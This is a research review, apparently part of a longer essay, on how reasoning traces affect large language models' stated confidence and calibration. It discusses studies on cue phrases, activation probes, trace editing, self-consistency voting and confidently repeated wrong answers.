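The wording of a trace might affect the answer probability even if stated confidence reveals little about the quality of the argument. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) collected traces from seven open models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions. They added "So, the answer is" to each trace, measured the probability of the chosen option, and used regression to find phrases of one to five words that were associated with high or low probabilities.

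For one version of DeepSeek-R1, higher confidence was associated with "looking", "yes" and "answer", but also with the hesitant-sounding "options hmm" and "option wait". Lower confidence was associated with "perhaps" and "really stuck". Meaningless repetitions such as "option option" and "step step" also affected confidence in several models. Many of these phrases had little or no relation to accuracy.

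Some phrases may be signs of a type of question rather than causes of confidence. "Pythagorean theorem" and "km upstream" went with low confidence, for example, probably because they occur in mathematics problems, which one of the five question sets supplied. Ozaki and colleagues therefore told the models to avoid the phrases that had gone with high confidence, and in a separate test told them to use those phrases. This is how the ECE changed:

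| Model | No instruction | Told to avoid the phrases | Told to use the phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen | 0.334 | 0.318 | 0.312 |
| R1 Qwen3 | 0.198 | 0.166 | 0.167 |
| Nemotron | 0.415 | 0.334 | 0.409 |
| Phi-4 (reasoning) | 0.199 | 0.194 | 0.209 |
| GPT-oss | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.197 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.329 | 0.205 | 0.245 |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.285 | 0.128 | 0.132 |

The table does not support Ozaki and colleagues' conclusion that the phrases cause overconfidence. Calibration improved in six models when they avoided the phrases, but it also improved in five when they used them. In Phi-4 mini, the instruction to use them cut accuracy from 66.0% to 24.5%. With an ECE of 0.132, its average confidence was then at most 0.377, which is hard to explain if the phrases raise confidence. Any extra instruction about wording may have changed how the models reasoned. A further test provides better evidence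 because it made the phrases less likely during writing without any instruction. This improved calibration in several models and mostly preserved accuracy.

Training can also make a model's wording more hesitant without lowering internal measures of its confidence. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that other researchers had trained further on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1. On graduate-level science questions, the average fell from 0.804 to 0.463 after the training, because the new traces were full of hesitation and self-correction. Two internal measures of confidence rose slightly. The one based on token probabilities went from 0.739 to 0.787, and the one based on hidden activations went from 0.841 to 0.888.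 In a similar comparison with Qwen2.5-7B, decisiveness fell from 0.959 to 0.584, while one internal measure barely changed and the other fell from 0.909 to 0.822.

This is consistent with Devic and colleagues' finding that words such as "maybe" help predict errors. Training can make hesitation more common in every trace while wrong traces still contain more of it than right ones.

It is also unclear which measure of confidence the wording should match. Gani and colleagues also used a third measure, the share of fresh continuations that agreed with each step. On a set of expert-level questions, QwQ-32B answered 11.2% correctly, while its average confidence on the three measures was 0.820, 0.607 and 0.700. All three measure confidence in the steps of the trace, not the final answer, so high values alongside low accuracy are not overconfidence in the usual sense. Prompts that had helped ordinary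 models match their wording to their confidence made almost no difference in reasoning models.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) compares how confidently a model words an answer with how consistently it repeats that answer. On a scale where 0.5 means the two are unrelated, the best current models typically score 0.5 to 0.7.

### Similar reasoning for opposite answers

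If the argument in a trace determined the answer and the model's confidence in it, opposite answers should come with noticeably different arguments. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested this by showing eight models documents that contradicted known facts. One prompt presented the document as a source the user had found. Another told the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. In 71 cases, the same model followed the document under one prompt and rejected it under the other.

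Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and scored how similar the two traces were in meaning. Traces that led to opposite answers had an average similarity of 0.784, compared with 0.817 for traces that led to the same answer and 0.140 for traces about unrelated questions.

In one pair, the document described Tsutomu Seki as a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote in both traces that Seki is a Japanese astronomer who co-discovered a comet in 1965 and teaches the guitar. In one trace, it then suggested that there might be another Tsutomu Seki and accepted "politician", while in the other it rejected that answer. It rated its confidence at 4 out of 5 both times, although the facts it had listed supported only one of the answers.

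The reasoning probably changed more than the 96% figure indicates. The score compares the meaning of whole texts, so two traces about Seki will be similar whatever they conclude, and a single "but" can reverse an argument without changing the score much. GPT-4o's traces did change with its answers. It cited specific facts when it followed the document and wrote that it did not know when it relied on its own knowledge.

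On obscure facts, the ratings correlated weakly (0.134) with whether the model had known the fact before it saw the document, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. On these numbers, neither the confidence nor the argument would be much use to people who monitor models, though Jeripity Venkata advises them to watch the confidence and not the argument.

### Errors that stated confidence misses

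De Langis and colleagues found that contradictions in a story left a clear signal in a model's activations but hardly affected its ratings. Errors in reasoning may have a similar effect. Chen, Hu and Hong (2025), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, took correct solutions to arithmetic and common-sense questions and had GPT-4o write wrong versions of individual steps. They trained probes on single attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. Probes on the best heads classified steps as right or wrong with up to 85% accuracy.

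They also trained a predictor on the most informative heads and compared it with stated confidence, this time on complete answers rather than steps. For LLaMA2-13B on WikiQA, a set of factual questions, the predictor had an ECE of 0.037 and an AUROC of 0.934, compared with 0.254 and 0.640 for stated confidence. The predictor learned from labelled examples, so the comparison shows that the activations contain useful information, not that the model could report it. Using such a predictor to choose between possible next steps raised the same model's average accuracy only from 57.2% to 58.7%.

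A signal that a step is wrong also does not show whether the final answer will be wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small models arithmetic problems with several steps and changed an earlier result to a wrong one. Probes detected the change with an AUROC above 0.98, but the same probes were close to chance at predicting which of these problems the model would get wrong. The models' stated confidence took only two values, and answers with the higher one were wrong about as often as answers with the lower one.

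Models catch some of their own mistakes when asked. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers to trivia questions and asked whether they were correct. The model accepted 98% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones. Among the wrong ones, its activations just after the answer predicted, with an AUROC of 0.958, which ones it would reject. The best combination of outward signals, including stated confidence, reached 0.715. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that stated confidence reflects only part of what the model has computed. However, the activations predicted the model's later verdict, which was usually mistaken when the answer was wrong.

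Some of the apparent awareness of errors may be awareness that a question is hard. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that activations at the first step of a trace predict success with an AUROC of 0.787, almost as well as activations from the whole trace. Such an early signal need not come from a mistake, since a hard question would also produce it. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) supports this reading. In reasoning models, a probe at the end of the trace was far better calibrated than stated confidence on factual questions. But it was poor at choosing between answers, and its high AUROC mainly reflected which questions the model knew the answers to.

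Asking for confidence after every step does not solve the problem. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) tested whether stated confidence drops when a model makes its first error, and found that models fail to detect errors as they happen. Uncertainty that someone else inserts into the trace does reliably affect how they repair their reasoning. A model that has just written "the Earth must therefore be closest in July" might well reconsider if the next words were "I am not sure about this", but the error is unlikely to make it write those words itself.

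## One-sided traces and traces that weigh alternatives

Reasoning models often write on their own that they are unsure, and their traces are less one-sided than an ordinary model's and usually less tidy. If a tidy argument inflates confidence, reasoning models should be better calibrated than ordinary ones, and tidying their traces should make the models overconfident. Experiments support both predictions, but they mostly changed how one-sided the trace was, and nearly all measured stated confidence.

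### Two kinds of trace compared

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built from the same four base models, each with about 32 billion parameters. They told every model to reason step by step, so they were comparing two kinds of trace. Each reasoning model answered six sets of questions, which gives 36 comparisons. They report that in 33 of them, the reasoning model beat its ordinary counterpart on every measure of calibration and ranking.

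The true count is slightly lower than 33, which wrongly includes R1-Distill-Qwen's result on mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro. R1-Distill-Qwen, a Qwen model trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, had a worse ECE on those questions than its counterpart (0.105 against 0.094). Two other reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, have identical figures on all six sets, so someone probably copied one model's results into the other's row. The overall pattern holds despite both errors.

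Qwen3 also provides the cleanest comparison, because the same model can write either kind of trace. In a variant of the test where models gave their confidence in words only, switching on Qwen3's long reasoning lowered its ECE from 0.169 to 0.079 on TriviaQA and from 0.370 to 0.246 on NonambigQA, a harder set of factual questions. Accuracy rose by less than three percentage points on either set, far too little to explain the drop in ECE.

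To find out when the improvement happens, Yoon and colleagues cut traces at eleven points from start to end and had the model answer and rate its confidence at each one. On the two factual sets, the reasoning models' calibration mostly improved steadily as the trace went on, while their accuracy hardly changed. The ordinary models showed no consistent improvement, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best with no trace. Fu and colleagues found that traces did similar harm to the answer probabilities of small models.

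When R1-Distill-Qwen was asked which Athenian reformer set up the Council of 500, it would have correctly answered "Cleisthenes" at every point in its trace, but its confidence changed. Its confidence rose when it recalled a supporting fact, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it ruled him out. The drop means that confidence in this trace did not simply build up with length.

### Removing the doubts and detours

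Yoon and colleagues then edited the traces of R1-Distill-Qwen, which is the closest thing to a direct test of whether coherence raises confidence. They had another model, GPT-4.1, rewrite each trace to lead directly to the same answer, keeping only what supported it. R1-Distill-Qwen then read the rewritten trace and gave an answer and its confidence in it. In a milder edit, GPT-4.1 removed words of doubt such as "I think" and "maybe" but kept every step, including the detours.

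| Trace before the answer | TriviaQA: accuracy | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC | NonambigQA: accuracy | NonambigQA: ECE | NonambigQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the passage assessing confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 | 49.4% | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without words of doubt | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 | 50.0% | 0.262 | 0.784 |
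| Straight line to the answer | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 | 50.0% | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 | 45.7% | 0.359 | 0.618 |

With the straightened traces, the ECE nearly quadrupled on TriviaQA and rose by three quarters on NonambigQA. Accuracy barely changed, so the increase must have come from a change in confidence. This is good evidence that the text of a trace affects stated confidence, because the model and the questions stayed the same.

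It is weaker evidence about coherence, because the edit changed several things at once. One trace is about which country's highest honour is the Order of the Elephant. In the original, the model first names Denmark, then considers Britain, Canada, Sweden and Norway, and settles on Denmark but expresses uncertainty. The straightened version says that the order is associated with Denmark and the Danish royal family, and concludes that it is Denmark's highest. It is 60 words long instead of about 250, and it leaves out the other countries and the uncertainty.

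The straightened trace is certainly more one-sided, but it is hardly a better story. A question about a single fact offers little to explain causally, and "associated with Denmark" does not explain why the order would be the country's highest. The edit also deleted the sentence in which the model described its own confidence, which the model could otherwise have converted directly into a rating. The model also had to rate an argument reworded by another model, GPT-4.1, although GPT-4.1 also made the milder edit, which had a smaller effect.

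Deleting the words of doubt accounts for about half of the rise in ECE, since the straightened traces lack those words too. Even this milder edit changed the content as well as the tone. It turned the model's failure to recall any order named after an elephant in Sweden or Norway into a claim that there are none, and a reader who believed that claim would be right to be more confident in Denmark.

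Without the words of doubt, the model was more overconfident but better at ranking its answers. Yoon and colleagues say the ranking improved because the model now gave almost every TriviaQA answer a confidence of either 65% or 95%. But using fewer levels turns differences in confidence into ties, which improves a ranking only if those differences were misleading. More likely, the words of doubt had lowered the model's confidence in right answers as well as wrong ones, unevenly enough to make the ranking worse.

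The results with no trace count against the idea that a tidy argument inflates confidence. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence is its accuracy plus the ECE. On TriviaQA that gives about 85% without a trace and 89% with a straightened one, and on NonambigQA about 82% and 84%. Accuracy rose by similar amounts, 3.4 and 4.3 points, so the straightened trace did not make the model noticeably more overconfident than it was without a trace. With the original trace, the same sum gives a mean confidence of at most 77% and 69%. The model seems to have started with high confidence, which the doubts and alternatives in the original trace then reduced.

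A further edit could separate coherence from one-sidedness. GPT-4.1 could keep the rival countries but connect them in an argument that neither Sweden nor Norway has such an order and that the British and Canadian honours have other names, which leaves Denmark. This trace should produce ratings as high as the straightened one if coherence inflates confidence, and ratings closer to the original if the alternatives hold confidence down. The researchers would need to keep the length and the expressions of doubt the same.

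In another test, which avoids the problem of another model's wording, Yoon and colleagues showed three ordinary models three sample traces from R1-Distill-Qwen and had them write their own in the same manner. All three became better calibrated on both datasets. GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 on TriviaQA and from 0.338 to 0.126 on NonambigQA, but the other two improved much less. The models may have copied the samples' cautious tone as well as the habit of considering other answers, so this test can't separate the effects of the two either.

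### Doubt that leads back to the same answer

When a trace appears to weigh alternatives, the model may mostly be rechecking one answer. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) examined the traces of three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on mathematics, science and general knowledge. The average trace had about eight sentences in which the model arrived at an answer and could have stopped, but in about 87% of traces all of these sentences gave the same answer.

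That figure understates how often the models considered other answers. Cheng and colleagues excluded tentative guesses of the form "maybe the answer is X", so they would not have counted Sweden and Norway in the trace about the elephant. The figure does show that these models rarely commit to one answer and then replace it with another.

Doubt in the trace may also result from low confidence. At each of the marked sentences, Cheng and colleagues asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9, and they used the ratings to steer its activations, much as Kumaran did with Gemma 4. The probability that the model continued with a word such as "Wait" or "Hmm" fell by 0.22 to 0.34 when they steered towards high confidence and rose by 0.36 to 0.42 when they steered towards low confidence. Steering towards high confidence from the middle of a trace onwards led the model to propose about four fewer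 answers and write about 1,300 fewer tokens, with little loss of accuracy.

So a model's confidence and the wording of its trace seem to influence each other. A model that is internally unsure writes more hesitantly, and Yoon and colleagues' edits show that hesitant text then lowers the model's reported confidence. The two effects are hard to tell apart in an unedited trace.

In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) tested whether doubt expressed in a trace predicts errors. They had GPT-4o label 15,282 traces from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Depending on the question set, reasoning models expressed doubt in 25% to 85% of their traces and ordinary models in 4% to 28%. On text questions, accuracy was 13.9 percentage points lower when the trace contained doubt. Because hard questions produce both doubt and errors, the researchers also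 sampled eight traces for each of 250 mathematics problems and compared traces for the same problem. In the reasoning model, accuracy was then only 0.6 points higher when the trace contained doubt, but 26.7 points higher when the model corrected itself.

This fits what happened when Yoon and colleagues deleted words expressing doubt. Doubt that appears in right and wrong traces alike can lower a model's average confidence, and so correct its overconfidence, without helping anyone find the errors.

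Nyandwi and colleagues found a much stronger link for traces whose certainty matched the strength of their reasoning. On text questions, 99.6% of the answers from these traces were right, compared with 20.0% of the rest. This gap can't be taken at face value, because GPT-4o was given the correct answers when it labelled the traces. That could easily have made it more likely to label the reasoning behind wrong answers as overconfident.

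### Confidence as a summary of the alternatives

In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) propose that stated confidence summarizes the alternatives that come up in the trace. They tested the same R1-Distill-Qwen model on 270 questions and controlled how long it reasoned. If the model tried to stop early, they added "Wait" to make it continue, and they cut it off at the limit.

With no reasoning, the model's stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.56. With up to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC reached 0.80 and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. On factual questions alone, 200 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 but barely changed accuracy, which rose from 51% to 53%.

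Reasoning had made the model much better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, but it was still overconfident. Its mean confidence was about 95% for right answers and about 80% for wrong ones. Its overall mean was therefore about 89%, 26 points above its accuracy of 63%.

Podolak and Verma then tested whether the uncertainty was visible in the text. They gave the traces to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, which listed every candidate answer and estimated how likely R1-Distill-Qwen was to choose each one. They summarized these probabilities as an entropy, which is zero when one candidate is certain and grows as the probability spreads out. In their illustration, a trace about the birthplace of Charles Babbage, the computing pioneer, leads the reader to give Cambridge 90% and London 10%, for an entropy of 0.47 bits. (Babbage was in fact probably born in London.)

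The reader's entropy identified wrong answers almost as well as the model's own confidence did after about 3,400 tokens of reasoning (AUROC 0.841 against 0.851). Podolak and Verma conclude that almost the entire confidence signal is in the trace. But the two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so they often ranked questions differently, and they may have identified errors partly for different reasons. For example, GPT-4o-mini knows many trivia answers itself, which could have affected its estimates even though its task was to predict the other model's choice.

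Besides alternatives, the traces could also contain explicit statements of confidence, because R1-Distill-Qwen was instructed to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned. In a sample trace about the Fitzwilliam Museum, it wrote that its confidence was high. The second model could use such a statement to judge confidence without counting the candidate answers. Removing these statements before the second model read the trace would have made the test more convincing.

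Podolak and Verma go further and argue that the model has no hidden sense of its own uncertainty and must write out the possibilities to discover it. Their own results count against this, since an AUROC of 0.66 on factual questions without reasoning is well above chance. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues also found that Gemma 3 stores an evaluation of its answer internally even without a trace. It is still plausible that writing out alternatives lets the model's stated confidence reflect much more of its uncertainty. If so, a coherent trace would produce high confidence when it leaves out rival answers, but not when it fairly considers a strong one.

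### Invented support and missed answers

A longer trace does not always bring up useful alternatives. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave 14 reasoning models factual questions to answer without access to sources. They told most of the models to answer only if sure, and varied how long each one reasoned. For most models, longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy or reduce the share of questions answered wrongly. On the SimpleQA questions, that share rose by 25% in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b and by 9% in GPT-5.

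Most of the new errors, including 95% of those made by gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, came from questions that the models had declined to answer after shorter reasoning. One question was about the year a researcher received an honour from a scientific association. After brief reasoning, gpt-oss-20b considered a few possibilities and declined to answer. With more reasoning, it suggested "maybe in 2005", mentioned a CV and a list of fellows that it could not consult, became "fairly sure", and gave a wrong answer.

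This trace best illustrates the worry about one-sided reasoning. The added text looks like evidence, but the model made it up to fit its earlier guess and would probably have done the same for 2004. The trace is only an illustration, though, and Zhao and colleagues measured whether models answered, not how confident they were, and a model can become more willing to answer without becoming more confident.

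They also report that wrong answers appear earlier in longer traces, which they see as a sign of confirmation bias. In gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, the wrong final answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. But the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so if those percentages held for traces of average length, the model wrote at least three times as many tokens before first giving the wrong answer at high effort. Their finding that wrong answers then recurred more often in longer traces is better evidence of confirmation bias.

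Two models, Grok-3 mini and a 14-billion-parameter version of R1-Distill-Qwen, instead gave fewer wrong answers after longer reasoning. In about nine out of ten cases where longer reasoning eliminated a wrong answer on SimpleQA, the model declined to answer rather than answering correctly. Longer reasoning can therefore lead to more attempted answers or fewer, depending on the model.

On problems with several solutions, a model can be overconfident because it stops looking for alternatives too soon. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* includes a task in which the model must find every group of numbers in a list that adds up to a target. In one example, the list has ten numbers and five groups add up to the target of 62, including 14 + 48 and 22 + 40. A model that finds only those two has made no arithmetic mistake, but it has found only 40% of the solutions. If it reports 95% confidence,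 it is overconfident by 55 percentage points by the benchmark's measure.

On the benchmark's timetabling task, ordinary models with short traces had an ECE above 78% in all three model families tested. Reasoning models with long traces had an ECE at least 18 points lower, although the open ones were still above 56%. Adding "Wait, there may be other solutions" after an ordinary model's first attempt helped it find more solutions and slightly reduced its overconfidence.

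These errors are larger than they would be on a question with one answer, partly because of how the benchmark measures them. It has models rate their confidence "in the proposed answer" and compares that rating with the share of all solutions found. But the phrase could refer to whether the listed solutions are correct or to whether the list is complete. For a list known to be incomplete, 100% would be a reasonable rating on the first reading and 0% on the second. Even so, the effect of long traces fits Podolak and Verma's account.

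### A second pass over the trace

If leaving out the case against an answer inflates a model's confidence, asking the model for that case should lower it. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence. The same model then received the question, trace and answer in a fresh session and was asked to rate the answer without changing it. One prompt asked the model to think about the trace, a second asked it to identify the flaws, and a third did the same as the second but hid the original rating.

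On average across three models, the neutral prompt made calibration slightly worse, while both requests for flaws improved it, most of all on SimpleQA. In one example, a model gave 1961 as the year the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a work from Richard Serra, with 75% confidence, when the correct year was 1969. Asked for flaws, it identified guesses in the trace based on the artists' biographies and lowered its confidence to 20%.

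The average combines opposite effects. The second pass improved calibration in o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was initially the best calibrated. The share of Claude's ratings between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

Their traces for a hard chemistry question suggest how this happens. All three models answered it wrongly. On a neutral second pass, o3-mini called its reasoning "internally consistent and chemically plausible" and kept its confidence at 95%. When asked to find flaws, it cited missing steps and dropped to 75%. Claude began at 90% and, when asked for flaws, mostly listed what its trace had got right, found nothing significantly wrong, and went up to 95%.

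In its neutral review, o3-mini gives the coherence of a trace as a reason for confidence in a wrong answer, as the claim about overconfidence predicts. But this is a single case, and the reasons a model writes may not have determined its rating.

The improvement in the other two models may also come from the wording of the request. A prompt to "identify the flaws" implies that there are some, so it could lower confidence in every answer. That would reduce overconfidence on average without better separating right answers from wrong ones, and Mei and colleagues don't report AUROC, which measures that separation. On StrategyQA, an easier set where the models were mostly right, the prompt that hid the original rating slightly worsened the average ECE, which is consistent with a general drop in confidence.

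### When reasoning helps calibration and when it hurts

Reasoning can improve calibration simply by making a model more accurate. Mei and colleagues increased the reasoning effort of o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from low to high. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, average accuracy rose by 10.8% and the ECE fell by 5.5%. As with the hard–easy effect, the models may not have become better at judging their own answers.

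On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and the ECE rose more. Mei and colleagues also examined the questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these is zero, so the ECE is the model's average confidence in its wrong answers. That confidence rose by 7 percentage points from low to high effort in o3-mini and by 2 in Claude. This supports the second premise of the claim, that confidence rises after reasoning even when the answer is wrong. The selection probably exaggerates the effect, though, because it leaves out questions where further reasoning corrected the mistake.

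Reasoning can also help without changing accuracy, as it did on factual questions for Yoon and colleagues and for Podolak and Verma. The model recalls other possible answers and becomes less sure when it cannot rule them out. Most of that benefit seems to come early. In Podolak and Verma's experiment, which started from no reasoning, AUROC rose by 0.24 within the first 500 tokens but only by about another 0.05 in the next 2,900. When Yoon and colleagues added "Wait" to finished traces, calibration did not reliably improve, perhaps because the model had no more alternatives to recall.

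Reasoning is most likely to hurt calibration when a model lacks the knowledge to answer and keeps writing anyway. For example, a model that doesn't know an obscure date cannot work it out from other facts, so by writing more it can only repeat its guess or invent support for it. Lacombe and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash overestimated climate scientists' confidence more after reasoning, possibly because it lacked the knowledge to judge it.

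## Agreement between repeated answers

A model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question may invent support for a guess, but the guess may vary between attempts. Researchers can check for this by asking the question repeatedly and measuring how often the answers agree.

### Voting over separate traces

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced voting as a way to make a chain of thought more accurate. Until then, a model had usually written one trace, with the most likely token at every step. Self-consistency replaces this with three steps:

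1. Prompt the model to reason before it answers.
2. Sample several traces, choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities, so that the traces can take different routes.
3. Collect the final answers, ignore the reasoning, and return the most common answer.

This improved accuracy on every task for all four language models in the original tests. Researchers later used the size of the majority as a measure of confidence.

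Agreement is separate from the coherence of any one trace, because it estimates how the model's answers are spread over all the traces it could write. In the earlier example, where a model's runs split evenly between two answers, agreement would be about 50%, even though each run gives its own answer 99%. The estimate is rough with few runs. If a model answers "July" 70% of the time, the share in ten runs has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

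Agreement is also not the probability that an answer is right. If a user picks one answer at random, average agreement can overstate accuracy but never understate it. The majority answer can be right more often than its agreement suggests, because voting discards scattered errors.

### Evidence that agreement works

Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, tested agreement on eleven models and nine datasets, including arithmetic word problems, planning tasks and questions that take several steps. They sampled 40 answers per question and compared Brier scores, where lower is better. These are the results for six of the models:

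| Model | Agreement | Best alternative tested |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.179 (probability of "True") |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.221 | 0.271 (stated confidence) |
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.154 (stated confidence) |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.154 | 0.252 (token probabilities) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.183 | 0.324 (token probabilities) |
| Olmo-7B | 0.202 | 0.514 (token probabilities) |

The large gaps in the last rows partly reflect a weak baseline. Token probabilities were the only alternative that Lyu and colleagues tried on the open models, and a score of 0.514 is twice as bad as always reporting 50%. The gains for the GPT models are smaller but still clear. Three to five samples were enough for a noticeable improvement.

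Asking for an explanation before the answer improved the larger models' Brier scores. This is evidence against the idea that reasoning always makes confidence less reliable, although a Brier score also improves when a model answers more questions correctly. Training models to follow instructions worsened their scores, raising Mistral-7B's from 0.183 to 0.216 (lower is better).

These models predate reasoning models. Welch and colleagues, who found that a trace badly damages the answer probability as a guide to errors, ran the same test on agreement. These are the prediction rejection ratios (PRR) for the smaller Qwen model, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance:

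| Questions | Direct answer | With trace | Reasoning-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |
| Photos that need outside knowledge | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 |
| Expert-level questions | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
| Visual mathematics | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

The answer probability ranked answers better than agreement on all four sets when the model answered without a reasoning trace, but agreement was better on all four with one, by a wide margin on visual mathematics (0.684 against 0.219). Adding the trace made agreement worse at ranking answers only on pet breeds, where reasoning doesn't help the model recognize the animal. Measuring agreement requires ten full traces for every question.

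### When the most common answer is wrong

Voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 30% of its traces and the same wrong answer in the other 70%. A vote over 11 samples goes wrong when at least six of them are wrong, and the chance of that is

Σ C(11, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to 11, which is about 0.92.

A single answer is wrong 70% of the time, a majority vote among three answers 78%, and a vote among eleven 92%. A vote among 101 answers is almost certain to be wrong.

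The samples in this calculation are independent, but unlike the witnesses in the earlier example, each is more likely to give one particular wrong answer than the right one. This may be because the model has learned a common misconception, such as that the Earth is closest to the Sun in summer. If the 70% chance of a wrong answer were spread evenly over seven wrong answers, the right answer would usually be the most common.

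Majority voting can't correct a mistake that most of the runs share. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a majority vote over three Gemini runs scored 77.4 on video questions, slightly below the 78.5 of a single plain call. On the questions the model got wrong, at least two of the three runs usually contained the same misreading, such as counting one object twice because it appeared in two shots.

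*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often voting hurts on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Two small models answered every question about 64 times. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. These shares were highest in chemistry, at 66.7% and 68.8% respectively.

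Yet overall accuracy rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. A question whose right answer appears in 5% of samples can lose only five percentage points, while some questions gained more than 60. We should expect many small losses from a model that gets a third of the questions right, so the headline figure overstates the harm. The more serious result for a user is that when agreement was highest, Qwen's majority answer was right only 52.5% of the time and Llama's only 28.6%, which is barely better than guessing.

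Bahuguna could not explain why agreement failed as a warning. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether a steady preference for one wrong answer would be enough to explain this. They estimated the model's preferences on each question from some batches of samples, simulated independent votes with those preferences, and compared the results with a held-out batch. For five open models, the simulation reproduced practically all of the agreement behind wrong majorities. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81–93% on GPQA Diamond and 59–78% on AIME, a mathematics competition. The remainder may come from the data, since different people had collected GPT-4.1's answers with their own prompts. The simulation cannot show where the preferences come from.

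### How often large majorities are wrong

The GPT-4.1 data come from Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, which analyses 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course collected from three sizes of the model, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, the results were:

| Model and prompt | Mean agreement | Majority answer right | Majority wrong when at least 80% agree |
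|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, plain prompt | 0.80 | 52% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain of thought | 0.79 | 58% | 28% |

The full GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent answers but was no more accurate than the mini version. The full model's answers reached 80% agreement on 77% of its results, and nearly half of those majority answers were wrong.

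The last two rows compare prompts on the same questions. Asking for a chain of thought raised accuracy and barely changed agreement, so the gap between agreement and accuracy shrank from 0.28 to 0.21. By this measure, reasoning made the model less overconfident, though the rise in the majority answer's accuracy was only borderline significant.

Some errors were very stable. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried them. Other errors depended on the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer on only 35% of them, so some of its earlier agreement came from an option's position in the list rather than from the science.

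Ding found a similar pattern in Claude Opus 4.7, which reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 questions and was wrong on 36% of those. However, its overall accuracy of 58% is surprisingly low for a leading model on this benchmark. Ding notes that some questions seem ambiguous or mislabelled. A wrong answer key would make a correct consensus look like a confident error, so the reported error rate may be too high. But *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) also found that errors repeated in every sample stay as common, or become more common, as models grow.

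### Whether reasoning makes errors agree

If a trace tends to support a misconception, reasoning might make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with two sizes of Qwen3, whose reasoning can be switched on and off. Each model answered every problem in five benchmarks eight times. Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match.

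Reasoning raised that chance in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.379 to 0.509 on competition mathematics and from 0.650 to 0.771 on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning leaves fewer and harder problems unsolved, which could have caused the increase by itself. But when Althoubi used only problems on which both modes had made at least two errors, the chance still rose in all nine comparisons with enough data.

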